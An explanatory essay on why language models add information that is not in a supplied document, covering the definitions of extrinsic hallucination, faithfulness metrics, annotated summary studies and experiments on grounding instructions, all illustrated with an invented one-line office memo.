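# Why language models add outside information to a supplied document or image, and what reduces it

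## What it means for an answer to go beyond its source

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People often ask it to summarise a report, answer a question from a set of passages, or describe an image or video. The material supplied with the request is the source. The answer often contains claims that are not in the source, some true and some false, and someone who reads only the answer cannot tell which claims came from where. Researchers study this as "hallucination", a word with several incompatible meanings.

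One invented example will do for the whole subject. An office memo consists of a single line:

> Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March.

Four models summarise it in one sentence each.

- From March, Lena Ortiz will head the Lyon office.
- Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from May.
- Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office, in south-eastern France, from March.
- Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March, replacing Paul Meyer.

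The opening sentence paraphrases the memo and adds nothing. The May sentence contradicts the memo. The France sentence adds that Lyon is in south-eastern France, which is true but not in the memo. The Meyer sentence also adds something that is not in the memo, but the model made it up, since nobody called Paul Meyer ever ran the office.

### Hallucination relative to a source

The standard vocabulary comes from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which defines hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey distinguishes two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the May sentence does. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, which describes both the France sentence and the Meyer sentence. In the survey's example of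 an extrinsic hallucination, a summary of a news article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has already started clinical trials, though the article contains nothing about China.

So an extrinsic hallucination can be true. Ji and colleagues state this outright, and add that such a fact can even be useful, because it gives the reader background. Most researchers are wary of it all the same, since nobody can verify it from the source. (How often added facts turn out to be true is something annotators have counted.)

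Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world. Some earlier authors treated the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms synonyms, but Ji and colleagues distinguish them. By their definitions, the France sentence is factual but unfaithful. If the memo contained a typing error and Ortiz really did start in May, the May sentence would also be factual, but it would still be an intrinsic hallucination.

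A source can support an answer that uses different words. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, discuss a passage in which a man called Deckard can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife. "Deckard can now purchase an animal for his wife" is faithful, although the model must know that goats are animals to write it. "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is an extrinsic hallucination, even though the model has recalled the fact correctly. A model may therefore use background knowledge to understand the source, but should not state that knowledge in its answer. I doubt that anyone can draw this line sharply, and "Lena Ortiz will lead an office in a French city" is a borderline case.

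### Rival meanings of the same words

Many researchers use these terms differently or don't define them at all. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report that the share of papers that explicitly define hallucination has declined steadily since 2021. They want to reserve the word for confident incorrect answers, but found that only 35% of the papers they audited used it that way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it in a similar sense, to mean plausible falsehoods. The France sentence is true, so it is not a hallucination under either definition.

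The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes extrinsic hallucinations as output that one cannot verify from the source or from external knowledge bases. The France sentence would not qualify, because one can verify it in any atlas. For modern models, the survey proposes dividing hallucinations into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination instead.

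*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains the redefinition most likely to cause confusion, partly because Ziwei Ji, who led the older survey, also co-wrote this paper. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input, including output that the input merely fails to support. Under these definitions the France sentence is intrinsic, because the memo does not support it, and not extrinsic, because the training data of any large model surely places Lyon in south-eastern France. This reverses the sentence's earlier label. The Meyer sentence appears to satisfy both definitions.

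One decent reason for this change is that many requests come with no source at all, and the older definition doesn't cover them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the new definition also gives each kind of hallucination a concrete body of evidence to test it against. Bang and colleagues also want to excuse a model whose answer is out of date but was correct when its training stopped. Other papers, such as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), have adopted the new definition.

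The drawback is that outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues have to build their own tests from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. Anyone can read the memo, however. The source is the obvious standard for judging whether an answer stays within it, so from here on "extrinsic" has its older, source-based meaning.

### Where an added fact can come from

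During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers also called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. A model can predict text about Lyon more easily if it has somehow encoded where Lyon is. The information a model can recall from its parameters, without a supplied document, is called its parametric knowledge.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of language models as stores of knowledge to the period just after BERT, an early Google model, and names two remaining limits: a model has no knowledge of events after its training, and even the largest models do poorly on facts that are rare in the training text. Both limits apply to Lena Ortiz's new job, so the model can get this fact only from the memo.

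Someone can paste the memo into the prompt by hand. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates that step. Bal and Puhan (2026) built a typical system for medical questions in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It splits 40,181 passages from the medical literature into chunks of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second model turns each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the ten chunks with the closest lists, and puts them into the prompt above the question. The language model then writes its answer. In a company's document system, a question about who runs Lyon next spring would retrieve the memo.

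Retrieval adds text to the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model therefore has both the memo and its parametric knowledge available when it writes the summary, and it needs both. Even the paraphrase depends on the parametric knowledge that heading an office means leading it. The model could not summarise without such knowledge, but the user can specify how much of it belongs in the answer.

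### Three kinds of prompt

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who grades an answer relies on a reference world, the body of facts that counts as true, and a conflict policy, the rule for which information takes precedence when two pieces disagree. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Neither is mistaken, because they are using different reference worlds.

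A prompt can settle the matter in advance, or fail to. For the Lyon memo:

- "Summarise this memo in one sentence, using only information in the memo." This contains a grounding instruction: the memo is the whole reference world.
- "Summarise this memo in one sentence, and add background from your own knowledge where it helps." This is a permissive prompt.
- "Summarise this memo in one sentence." This is a neutral prompt, with a source and a task and no word about outside knowledge.

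The France sentence clearly violates the grounding instruction. Under the permissive prompt, it is what the user asked for, though it is still an extrinsic hallucination by definition. The Meyer sentence is a fault under all three prompts.

People disagree about neutral prompts, where the user has not said whether the answer should stay within the source. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, hold that an ideal model passes on only what the source states or implies. In their example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, is asked where the band One Direction comes from. It gives the right answer, London, but also mentions Mullingar, which is correct but absent from the supplied passage. They count the response as only partially faithful. Ji and colleagues observe that the tolerance for added information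 depends on the task. It is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where replies are also meant to be engaging.

Some published prompts don't fit neatly into one of these types. Adlakha and colleagues use a neutral prompt, "Please answer the following question given the following passages", and a second version that also tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the passages do not contain or imply the answer. This addition is a narrow grounding instruction, since it covers missing answers but does not forbid the model from adding to an answer it has found. Bal and Puhan's prompt is much stricter. It restricts the model to the retrieved documents, requires a citation for each claim, prescribes a phrase for insufficient evidence, and prohibits additions and speculation. If such a prompt changes the answers, one cannot tell which of its parts caused the change.

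The word "neutral" can be misleading when it describes a prompt. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, calls his default prompt deliberately neutral, meaning that it sets no length. But the prompt also asks the model to use only the data supplied, which makes it a grounding instruction in the sense used here. Whether such an instruction changes what models add has to be tested.

### Counting claims and counting words

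To compare prompts or models, researchers need a number for how much of an answer the source supports. The usual method is to split the answer into small claims and check them one by one. *FActScore* (2023) made this popular with "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. The score is simple:

> support score = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

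An answer goes beyond its source when it makes a claim the source doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Es and colleagues automate this check by prompting a language model twice. The model first turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements, then gives a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the source supports each one. On questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, their method agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on which of two answers was more faithful to the page. This was a fairly easy test, though, because a model had written one of the two answers without seeing the page.

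Adlakha and colleagues propose K-Precision, a cruder measure that is easier to compute. It is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the source. It does not penalize an answer for leaving out source material, since a good answer may use only a small part of a long passage.

The France sentence makes three claims: Ortiz will lead the Lyon office, she starts in March, and the office is in south-eastern France. The memo supports two of them, so the support score is 2/3, or 0.67. For K-Precision, each word counts as one token, and "south-eastern" counts as one word. Nine of the sentence's twelve words are in the memo, which gives 9/12, or 0.75. The scores for all four sentences, calculated the same way, are as follows.

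| Sentence | Support score | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase ("will head") | 2/2 = 1.00 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| May | 1/2 = 0.50 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| France | 2/3 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Meyer | 2/3 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

K-Precision gives the paraphrase and the contradiction the same score because each changes one word and the method doesn't account for which word matters. A model could also score 1.00 by copying the memo, a weakness Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, over 544 responses, K-Precision had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements of faithfulness, not far below the 0.55 of GPT-4 acting as judge. An older score that measures overlap in both directions had a slightly negative correlation.

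The support score does separate the paraphrase from the contradiction. But neither measure can distinguish the France sentence from the Meyer sentence, a true addition from an invention. Both are measures of faithfulness, and for factuality someone has to look outside the memo. Nor does a bare support score show whether an unsupported claim contradicts the source or merely goes beyond it. For that a checker needs three labels, such as the supported, contradicted and unverifiable that Santillana uses. (Image captions have scores of their own, which count objects.)

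The score also depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. The France sentence scores 0 as a single claim, but 2/4 if "in France" is separated from "in the south-east". Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, note that very small claims lose context such as dates, while one wrong detail in a larger claim makes the whole claim count as wrong. They therefore keep a core statement and score its qualifiers separately. Mistakes in the splitting itself seem to be a smaller problem. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had split off and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

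Scoring an answer claim by claim also gives every claim equal weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states explicitly, so a harmless note on geography lowers the score as much as an invented predecessor. An answer can also mislead as a whole even when each claim is supported. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that blends an American football figure with a swimmer of the same name. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact separately.

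A model can also score high by writing very little. For example, "Lena Ortiz will lead an office" scores 1.00. Santillana measured this with Formula 1 race data, where he could list every fact that a good explanation should cover. In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the best-supported claims of the six models, at 0.89, but it covered only 46% of those facts and ranked last when he gave coverage equal weight.

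Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes an entire summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that when people label a whole summary at once, their labels often behave more like an average, so a long summary with one unsupported detail can easily be labelled faithful. In one large collection of summaries, 14% of those that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five of the study's judge models flagged as unfaithful. A human reviewer then checked 27 flagged sentences from a sample of these summaries and confirmed that 24 were unfaithful.

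Finally, a score called "faithfulness" may not measure whether a source supports the answer. Bal and Puhan used the evaluation tool DeepEval to score their system with retrieved documents and without them, when every answer came from parametric knowledge alone. The answers without documents scored 0.978 for faithfulness, higher than the 0.89 to 0.90 for answers with documents. They explain that this happened because there was no source to contradict. A check that looks only for contradictions would also give full marks to the France and Meyer sentences.

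## What annotated summaries show about added information

Researchers can measure how often summaries go beyond their source by paying people to compare each summary with its source and mark whatever does not match. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), the model for later studies of this kind, predates today's chatbots. It used 500 articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. Four programs trained on XSum each summarised every article in one sentence. Three annotators compared these 2,000 summaries, and the 500 by journalists, with the articles. A summary counted as containing extrinsic content only if all three annotators gave that label to at least one of its words.

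Even by this strict rule, 63% to 72% of each program's summaries contained extrinsic content, and 17% to 20% misrepresented something in the article. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One program's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected, although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

These rates are unusually high. Ji and colleagues cite an analysis of three other systems that found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries. XSum probably accounts for part of the gap, because a program cannot do well on it by copying a sentence from the article.

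### Reference summaries with facts of their own

Of the journalists' summaries, 73.1% contained extrinsic content, a higher share than for any of the four programs. This is because the BBC summary is the article's opening sentence, which XSum separates from the rest. A journalist may give the year of an election in that sentence and never repeat it. The year is correct, but a reader can't learn it from the remaining text.

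The programs learned from such pairs by predicting the journalist's sentence word by word. If most of those sentences contain facts that the article lacks, a program learns to include such facts in its summaries, but it can get them only from its own weights. Suppose a company trained a model on thousands of memos whose official summaries always named the outgoing manager. The model would learn to name one for the Lyon office too, using a plausible name such as Paul Meyer if the memo gave none.

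ROUGE, the standard automatic score at the time, could reward added information because it measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. A correct guess at the year could earn points that a strictly faithful summary could not. In the annotated sample, ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was at most 0.20.

Maynez and colleagues were not surprised that models trained on these references added facts, but they do not attribute every error to the references. The models misrepresented the articles more than twice as often as the journalists did, which is hard to attribute to the references. The researchers also did not train a model on cleaned references, so their results do not show how many of the additions would have disappeared.

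In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the unfaithful summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The figure needs some care because the annotators judged whole sentences, and a sentence passed only if all three called it factual. A sentence with one wrong name therefore failed even if it also added a true fact. A fifth program, which the study left out of the human evaluation because of its poor automatic scores, produced such a mix when it wrote about the 2016 London mayoral election and "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". The year is correct, though the article doesn't mention it, but Zac Goldwin does not exist.

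Two of the programs had much the same design, but one started from the weights of BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text, and the other started from random weights. Out of 500 summaries each, the BERT version wrote 33 that contained extrinsic content but were still true, and the other wrote 17. These counts are small, but they fit the idea that the true additions come from parametric knowledge.

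The programs received only an article, with no prompt, so anything they added resulted from tendencies acquired in training.

### Whether a true addition is a fault

Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided the result is factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They point out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. They also acknowledge that the field had not agreed on whether such additions are acceptable.

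Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) made the fullest case for true additions in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In their main example, an article on asylum seekers refers to "Mr Juncker", and a summary by BART, a model from Facebook, calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article gives neither his first name nor his office, so the summary is more helpful to a reader who has never heard of him. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, also see a use for outside knowledge, and their method of reducing hallucinations links it to the people, places and organisations in a text.

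Cao and colleagues also counted how often such additions are true. Two of them and three graduate students checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, and searched the web for any that the article did not support. The articles supported 68% of the details. Another 441 (15.5%) were added and true, and 421 (14.8%) were added and either false or impossible for the annotators to confirm. Roughly half of the added details were therefore true, whereas the earlier finding was that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately and tested a newer model.

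An even split between true and false additions is about the least helpful result for a reader, who can neither trust the additions nor dismiss them. "European Commission President" looks just as an invented title would. A reader with the article at hand can see that the title is not in it, but would still have to look it up to know whether it is correct.

In *RAGTruth*, which covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count added information as a hallucination even when it might be true. Examples include the name of a local officer and the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Their reason is that models are fairly likely to get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge can be out of date.

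A defender of true additions could answer that software might do the sorting. Cao and colleagues built a detector for this purpose, which calculates two probabilities for each name, date or number:

> prior = P(detail | rest of the summary)
>
> posterior = P(detail | rest of the summary, article)

The prior is the probability a model gives a detail without the article, and the posterior is the probability a model gives it with the article. If the article doesn't make a detail more likely, the detail is probably wrong. In the Lyon example, "south-eastern France" should get a high probability from the word "Lyon" alone. "Paul Meyer" should get a low one, and the memo does not raise it. A simple classifier then finds the labelled details most similar to the new one in these two probabilities and in whether they occur in the article, and gives the new one the label that most of them have.

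The detector classified details it had not seen before as true or false with 91% accuracy. A program that called everything true would have scored about 85%, because about 85% of the details in the collection were true, whether they came from the article or from outside it. The detector is a real improvement over that baseline, but readers would still need to check for false details.

The objection to true additions seems the stronger position whenever someone will act on the summary, because a reader who wanted to save time now has to look up each unfamiliar detail. The Juncker example also makes the case for allowing such additions look slightly better than it is, since models tend to be most reliable about famous people, who need the least explanation.

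### Chat models under a neutral prompt

RAGTruth covers models that follow instructions rather than specially trained summarisers. It contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on where it was. Marking words should guard against the averaging that Zhang, Feng and Zhou found when people label a whole summary at once.

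The prompt for the collection's 943 news articles was neutral. It began "Summarize the following news within", followed by a word limit and the article. Annotators found hallucinations in 30.9% of the summaries of older articles and 27.6% of the summaries of recent ones. These figures are averages across models, and the rates for individual models differ widely, as shown in the following table, which is calculated from the study's counts.

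| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Marked passages | Possibly true additions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8% | 80 | 10 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 22.5% | 245 | 27 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 31.3% | 342 | 28 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 46.0% | 517 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4% | 828 | 52 |

(The number before "B" is the number of parameters in billions.) Niu and colleagues varied the prompt's wording slightly from model to model, but hardly enough to explain a range from 6% to 65%. When a prompt leaves open whether to add outside information, the model's training apparently determines whether it does.

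The last column covers additions that annotators labelled as possibly true. Surprisingly, only 175 of the 2,072 marked passages received this label, which is about one in every 32 summaries, and for GPT-4 one in every 94. Most of the marked passages were plain errors, and true asides like the one about south-eastern France were rare. However, the prompt limited each summary to a quarter of the article's length, with a maximum of 200 words. This left little room for background, and longer summaries might well include more of it.

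Across the collection, unsupported additions were considerably more common than contradictions. Many of these additions look like guesses at what usually happens. One article says that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman met the surviving members of a band again at a premiere in 2006. A model writes that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere. When a customer review praises a bar's "amazing happy hour", a model adds that it runs from 4 pm to 7 pm. When a recipe calls for onions, a model writes "cooked onions".

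In the news summaries, hallucinations tended to come towards the end. They were also more frequent for longer articles, rising from 0.29 marked passages per summary for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. However, the word limit grew with the article, so longer articles also had longer summaries, which have more room for errors. It is unclear from these figures whether the increase came from the length of the articles or the length of the summaries.

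RAGTruth also has two tasks with grounding instructions. In one, the models answered everyday questions, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound. The prompt required an answer "strictly based on the following 3 passages" and included a set reply to use if the passages did not contain the answer. In the other, the models described a restaurant or bar from a table of data and customer reviews. The prompt limited them to the data and ended with "Don't make up information".

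The annotators found hallucinations in 29.8% of the news summaries, 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the business descriptions. Possibly true additions made up 29% of the marked passages in the answers and 8% of those in the summaries.

These numbers can't show what a grounding instruction does, because no model received the same source both with and without it. The same annotators judged the same six models throughout, but the three tasks differ in much more than the prompt, which could explain why the instruction appears to do nothing or even backfire. Models know a great deal about everyday health questions, so they have more true things to add. Business data contains empty fields, which models often read as "no", and this accounts for about 18% of the marked passages in that task.

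### Several documents, and topics that none of them mention

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, summarize several documents at once. Each model was given sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted list of what they contained on a particular subtopic. The documents came with lists of the separate pieces of information in them, and GPT-4o-mini checked each bullet against the pieces that belonged to the subtopic. A bullet that matched none of them counted as hallucinated. By this measure, 20% to 45% of the content was hallucinated for news and 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents.

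The 75% includes bullets that report a document accurately but stray from the subtopic, so it is not a rate of invention. Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 bullets by hand and found that most errors were off-topic material, repetitions, or bullets so general that they merely restated the topic. They counted partial matches as correct, and report that this choice makes a difference of around 30% for conversations but less than 5% for news.

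In another experiment by Belem and colleagues, a stricter prompt raised the measured hallucination rate. When the models had to list only information that several of the documents shared, their lists became shorter, but the rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Belem and colleagues suggest that models struggle to identify shared information. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because an accurate bullet taken from a single document had been acceptable before and now counted as an error.

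In 250 cases, they also asked for a summary of a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They had told the models to answer "No insights found" if the documents contained nothing on the subtopic. This is a narrow grounding instruction, much like the "I don't know" version that Adlakha and colleagues used for questions. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 did best, at about 29%. All the models gave the "No insights found" answer less often as the number of documents grew.

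So these models often gave an answer when they should have given none, even when explicitly allowed to decline. They did not necessarily draw on parametric knowledge, because a model asked about a missing subtopic can also fill its list with related material from the documents. Given what the manual check found, that probably happened often.

### A leaderboard that forbids outside knowledge

The models in these studies are now old. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval and for detecting hallucinations, publishes a frequently cited hallucination leaderboard that covers newer ones. The version it launched in November 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model summarises every article, and Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts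 as hallucinated.

The prompt's first rule forbids outside information. The model must summarise "using only the information in the given passage", and the rule continues, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Other rules limit the summary to 20% of the original length and require it to keep the passage's tone. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model must reply with a set sentence saying that it cannot summarise it.

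The ban on inference goes further than the usual definition of faithfulness, which lets a summary state what the source implies.

At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while its much more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since succeeded all of these, but the results show that a more capable model does not necessarily stay closer to its source.

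These scores also show that, if the detector is right, models still add some outside information when explicitly told not to. They don't measure how often models do this under neutral prompts, although people sometimes quote them as a measure of a model's general tendency to make things up. A model that scores 3.3% may rarely add anything under any prompt, or it may add a good deal unless told not to.

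Like the support score, the rates don't separate contradictions from additions, or true additions from false ones. Refusals don't count against a model, so one that declined all the difficult articles could look very faithful. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

Automatic judges also make many mistakes. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) compares two ways of prompting such a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, on summaries that people had already labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing would score 50%. On one collection, with summaries by ten models, an ordinary grading prompt reached 65.2%, while a prompt that also included human-labelled summaries of the same article reached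 77.6%. On the RAGTruth news summaries, the two prompts reached 80.3% and 84.9%. These figures are for o3-mini, not Vectara's detector, but they are a good reason to give little weight to differences of one or two points between models on any leaderboard with an automatic judge.

Vectara reports that hallucination rates are much higher on the new leaderboard than on the old one, and attributes this to longer and harder articles. That is plausible, since within the new collection rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for long articles than for short ones. But Vectara also changed the wording of the prompt. Running the same models on the same articles with each prompt would show whether the wording made a difference.

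## Experiments that add or remove the grounding instruction

Companies that make language models advise developers to write a grounding instruction whenever answers have to stay within a supplied text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, offers two sample instructions and leaves the choice to the developer. The strict one begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context" and tells the model to decline with a set sentence, "even if a user insists" on an answer. The permissive one makes the documents the default source, but lets the model use its own knowledge if the question needs basic facts that the documents lack and the model is confident of the answer.

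Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends telling Claude, the company's model, to use only the documents provided and not its general knowledge. It also recommends giving Claude explicit permission to answer "I don't know", which it says can "drastically reduce false information". Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that without such an instruction, Gemini may use its own knowledge, which might conflict with the supplied text. For example, if the text treats crabs as fictional animals, the model may go back to what it learned in training. The guide recommends stating that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session.

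This advice implies that models don't stay within a source by default. If they did, developers would not need special wording for it. But the guides contain no measurements, so they can't show how often a model adds outside information under a neutral prompt, or how well the recommended sentences work.

OpenAI's advice has changed from model to model. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that in legal, financial and similar work the model should scan its answer for claims "not grounded in context" before finishing. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to define which statements need support and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It warns against automatically treating missing evidence as a factual "no", the mistake that models in RAGTruth made with empty fields in business data. A sample instruction for edits and summaries includes the words "Do not add new claims".

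OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to the company's newest models, gives no advice on keeping an answer within supplied text. The guide concentrates on behaviours OpenAI has seen in these models, so the problem might have become less common, or OpenAI might just have considered other matters more urgent. One of the sample prompts, for messages to outside readers, includes an instruction to provide the background those readers need. A developer who used it to turn the Lyon memo into a press release might well get the France sentence.

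The wording of a grounding instruction may matter too. Google Cloud warns that a broad "do not infer" can make Gemini fail at basic logic or arithmetic, or stop it from combining information from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the text but not to introduce outside information. However, a longer sample prompt in the same guide forbids inference, as does Vectara's leaderboard prompt. Google Cloud also recommends putting restrictions at the end of the prompt, whereas OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 did best with instructions both before and after the documents, and that instructions given only once worked better before the documents than after.

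### A prompt without any facts

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) comes close to changing only the grounding instruction, a comparison that RAGTruth lacks. The experiments covered six models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

The source was a list of facts from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain. Each fact is a "triple" of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo took 125 questions from two existing collections and extracted up to 50 triples for each question. Some triples formed the chain of facts that leads to the answer, and the rest were true facts about related things.

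The strict prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts". It also required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by a list of the facts used as evidence. The permissive prompt told the model to use the information "along with your own knowledge" and did not specify a layout.

Canedo scored the answers by F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer:

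> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that are also in the model's answer. Suppose the question is who will lead the Lyon office and the reference answer is "Lena Ortiz". The reply "Lena Ortiz from March" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A refusal scores 0. F1 therefore measures whether answers are correct, and a model can score high without using the source.

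If the prompt contains no facts, any correct answer has to come from parametric knowledge. Canedo replaced the list of facts with the sentence "No facts are available" and asked each model all 125 questions, for a total of 750 trials. The average F1 was 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 without the restriction. The models could evidently answer a fair number of these questions from memory, but with the strict prompt they gave almost none of those answers. When the instruction was reworded as "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below", the average was 0.019, so the effect does not depend on one particular phrase.

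Canedo is inconsistent about which prompt produced the 0.299. It is first described as the permissive prompt. A later passage describes it as a third prompt, a plain instruction to "answer to the best of your knowledge", and a results table lists the permissive prompt without facts as "not run". Both prompts invite the model to use what it knows, so the experiment compares forbidding outside knowledge with encouraging it. It didn't test a neutral prompt, which might score anywhere between the two.

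The required format could also account for part of the difference. The strict prompt requires a list of supporting facts from the supplied material. A model that has received no facts cannot produce that list, so it might be less likely to answer even without the word "only" in the prompt. Canedo acknowledges that the strict prompt combines a restriction with a format, and did not test the two separately.

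Even with these reservations, the drop from 0.299 to 0.035 is large enough to be good evidence that these models can largely keep outside information out of their answers when told to. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since few people supply an empty source.

### Wrong facts and correct facts

In a more realistic failure, a search returns the wrong documents. Canedo simulated this by pairing each question with the facts for another question. The table shows the average F1 in each condition.

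| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Prompt that allows own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (unclear which prompt) |

When given the wrong facts, the models gave almost no correct answers under the strict prompt, which Canedo attributes to models declining to answer. Under the permissive prompt, they scored 0.231. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest, so nearly all of their correct answers came from memory.

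The models differed a good deal under the permissive prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong facts, slightly above its 0.334 with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 managed only 0.027. So for some models an irrelevant source nearly put a stop to correct answers from memory, even though the prompt allowed them. (The scores with wrong facts and with none come from different prompts, so small differences between them mean little.)

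Irrelevant text does much less harm when the source contains the answer. Canedo also tested four of the models under the strict prompt with sources that kept the chain of facts leading to the answer but replaced the rest with facts from another question. F1 rose by 0.003, which is no measurable change.

The most important practical question is how much the grounding instruction hurts performance when the source is right. The top row of the table shows a drop of 0.048, but Canedo declines to treat this as the instruction's effect, for a reason that could also apply to other experiments of this kind.

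Before scoring each reply, a program extracted the answer, looking first for a line beginning "Answer:". The strict prompt requires such a line, so the program always found one in those replies. Under the permissive prompt, a model might write "According to the facts, Lena Ortiz will take over in Lyon", and the program then had to use a second method designed for free text. On the same set of replies, the strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the second method was switched on and to raise F1 by 0.039 when it was switched off. Both results were statistically significant.

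More data would not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the layout, since the two change together and the scoring depends on the layout. Canedo proposes asking for the same layout in both prompts, checking that the scoring program reads both kinds of reply equally well, and varying the restriction and the list of evidence independently.

The scoring problem hardly affects the wrong-facts row. According to Canedo's figures, switching off the second method lowers that row's permissive score by about 0.005, so it stays far above the strict score.

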